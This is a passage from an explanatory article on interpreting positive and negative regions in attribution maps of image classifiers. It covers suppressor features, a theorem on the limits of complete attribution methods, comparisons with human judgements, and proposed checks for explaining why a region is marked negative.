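| Score, $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Wall's attribution, zero baseline | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wall's attribution, realistic replacements | +0.10 | +0.54 |

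With the zero baseline, the map colours the wall blue (negative) in bright light and red (positive) in dim light. Both signs describe the model correctly, and a removal test with the same baseline would confirm them. In bright light, for example, setting the wall to zero raises the score from 1 to 1.5. But the negative sign doesn't mean that such walls are typical of the other class.

In the last row, a generator replaces the wall with values that are plausible given the object patch. In bright light, the average score after replacement is 0.905, so the real wall contributes about +0.10. In dim light, the average is 0.462 and the wall contributes +0.54. The wall now has a positive value in both photographs because the classifier can use it to infer that $s$ is 1. A map with a zero baseline and a map with realistic replacements can therefore disagree in sign even though both are correct for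 their own kind of removal.

In 2023, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the behaviour of many popular explanation methods on a similar problem with two features. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero value. This is a fault in a map meant to show which features are related to the class, but not in one meant to show what the model uses. Their result doesn't show how often trained image classifiers rely on suppressors, though learning to subtract the lighting or the background seems useful for a network.

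Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to look at how each measurement varies with the model's output instead of at the measurement's weight. In the example, the wall's brightness has zero covariance with the score, because $d$ and $s$ are independent, while the object patch has positive covariance. This correctly identifies the suppressor, but the method needs many examples and describes the data as a whole, so it can't explain the score of a single photograph. For images, the same patch would also have to show comparable things in every picture, which is realistic for aligned medical scans but much less so for photographs of animals.

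### What a complete map cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem in 2024 that sets a more general limit. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. The theorem also requires a sufficiently flexible set of possible models, which neural networks easily provide. Under these conditions, for some questions about a model's behaviour near an image, answers based on the map can be no more reliable than guesses.

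Suppose two classifiers take a one-pixel image, and both give a score of 0 when the pixel is black and −0.4 at its actual brightness of 0.8. A complete map with a black baseline must give the pixel −0.4 for both classifiers. But if the pixel brightens to 0.9, the first classifier's score falls to −0.5 and the second's rises to −0.3.

| | Black pixel | Actual brightness, 0.8 | Brightness 0.9 | Attribution |
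|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Second classifier | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Someone who has only the map can't tell whether brightening the pixel will raise the score. Any rule based on the map gives the same answer for both classifiers, so its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Linearity helps extend the argument to images with many pixels. The flexibility of neural networks matters because the two scores have to bend differently between and beyond the same two points, which they couldn't do in a linear model.

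Negative values can still be useful under the theorem. In the example, the map correctly shows that turning the pixel black would raise the score by 0.4, although even this may fail when several pixels interact, as some earlier examples showed. The theorem describes what can happen for some models in a flexible set, and ordinary training may rarely produce the worst cases. It also covers only complete methods. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, immediately distinguishes the two classifiers, but only for very small changes.

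Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. Here, one run of each classifier at brightness 0.9 is enough. For a photograph, one would ask, for example, whether the log-odds of "elephant" would rise if grass replaced the zebra, rather than whether the zebra is "negative".

### Agreement with people

One could also ask people which parts of a picture count for and against a class, and compare their judgements with a signed map. Close agreement would show that the map is plausible but not that it is faithful, because the classifier may use something that people ignore.

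Tongloy and Jomtarak's pictures of leopards had a thin dark frame that the other classes lacked. In one qubit classifier they tested, a median of 89% of the net evidence for "leopard" lay in a border two pixels wide, which covered 23% of the picture. When they replaced the border with the picture's mean colour, the classifier's accuracy on leopards fell to 10%. Most people would presumably have marked the spots as the evidence, so a map that agreed with them would have hidden the classifier's reliance on the border.

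The same applies to negative evidence. Most people would probably say that a zebra counts against "elephant". For the imaginary Classifier C in the first section, the zebra lowered the probability of "elephant" but raised its logit, so a correct logit map would give the zebra a positive sign. Signed human judgements can't replace a removal test, but they are useful for finding out whether readers understand a map, and where they differ from the map, they can point to a surprising region that deserves the test.

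### Working out why a region is blue

A negative region may be a rival object, part of the context, a suppressor or an artefact of the method. Changing the image should have different effects in these cases, so the following checks can help to tell them apart. The checks are proposals based on the examples above, and no published study has tested them as a set.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
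|---|---|---|
| Rival object | Replace only the object, leaving its surroundings in place | The rival's logit falls, and the log-odds of the target rise with several baselines |
| Context | Remove any rival object but keep the surroundings, then put the same surroundings behind other examples of the target | The log-odds stay low wherever these surroundings appear |
| Suppressor | Change a property such as lighting in the region alone, then in the region and the target together | The first change moves the score, and the second has much less effect |
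| Artefact | Change the baseline, shuffle the network's weights, and compare with regions known to be neutral | The blue depends on the baseline, survives the shuffling, or is no stronger than in neutral regions |

A fall in the rival's logit isn't enough to identify a rival object. In the earlier example with dry grass, uncovering the grass raised the "zebra" logit by 1.5 although the photograph contained no zebra, so the object and its surroundings need separate tests. A user might replace the zebra with more grass, then restore the zebra and replace the grass with sand. If only the first change raises the log-odds of "elephant", the zebra is the better explanation. If both do, the classifier probably uses both, and the map should not be described as showing the zebra's effect alone.

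In the suppressor check, adding 0.3 to the brightness of the wall alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.7, while adding 0.3 to both patches leaves it at 1. Real changes in lighting affect colours and shadows less evenly, so the score will rarely stay exactly the same. Comparing other photographs of the same class, taken in different light, also helps. A region that turns from blue to red as the light changes is more likely to be a suppressor than a rival, provided that changing the baseline doesn't also flip its sign.

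The artefact check matters most for faint or speckled blue regions. A sign that changes with the baseline isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't support a general claim about the region's presence. Training a second network from a different random start can also help. If the region is blue in only one network's map, the sign may still be correct for that network, but it shouldn't be presented as a property of the photograph or the class.
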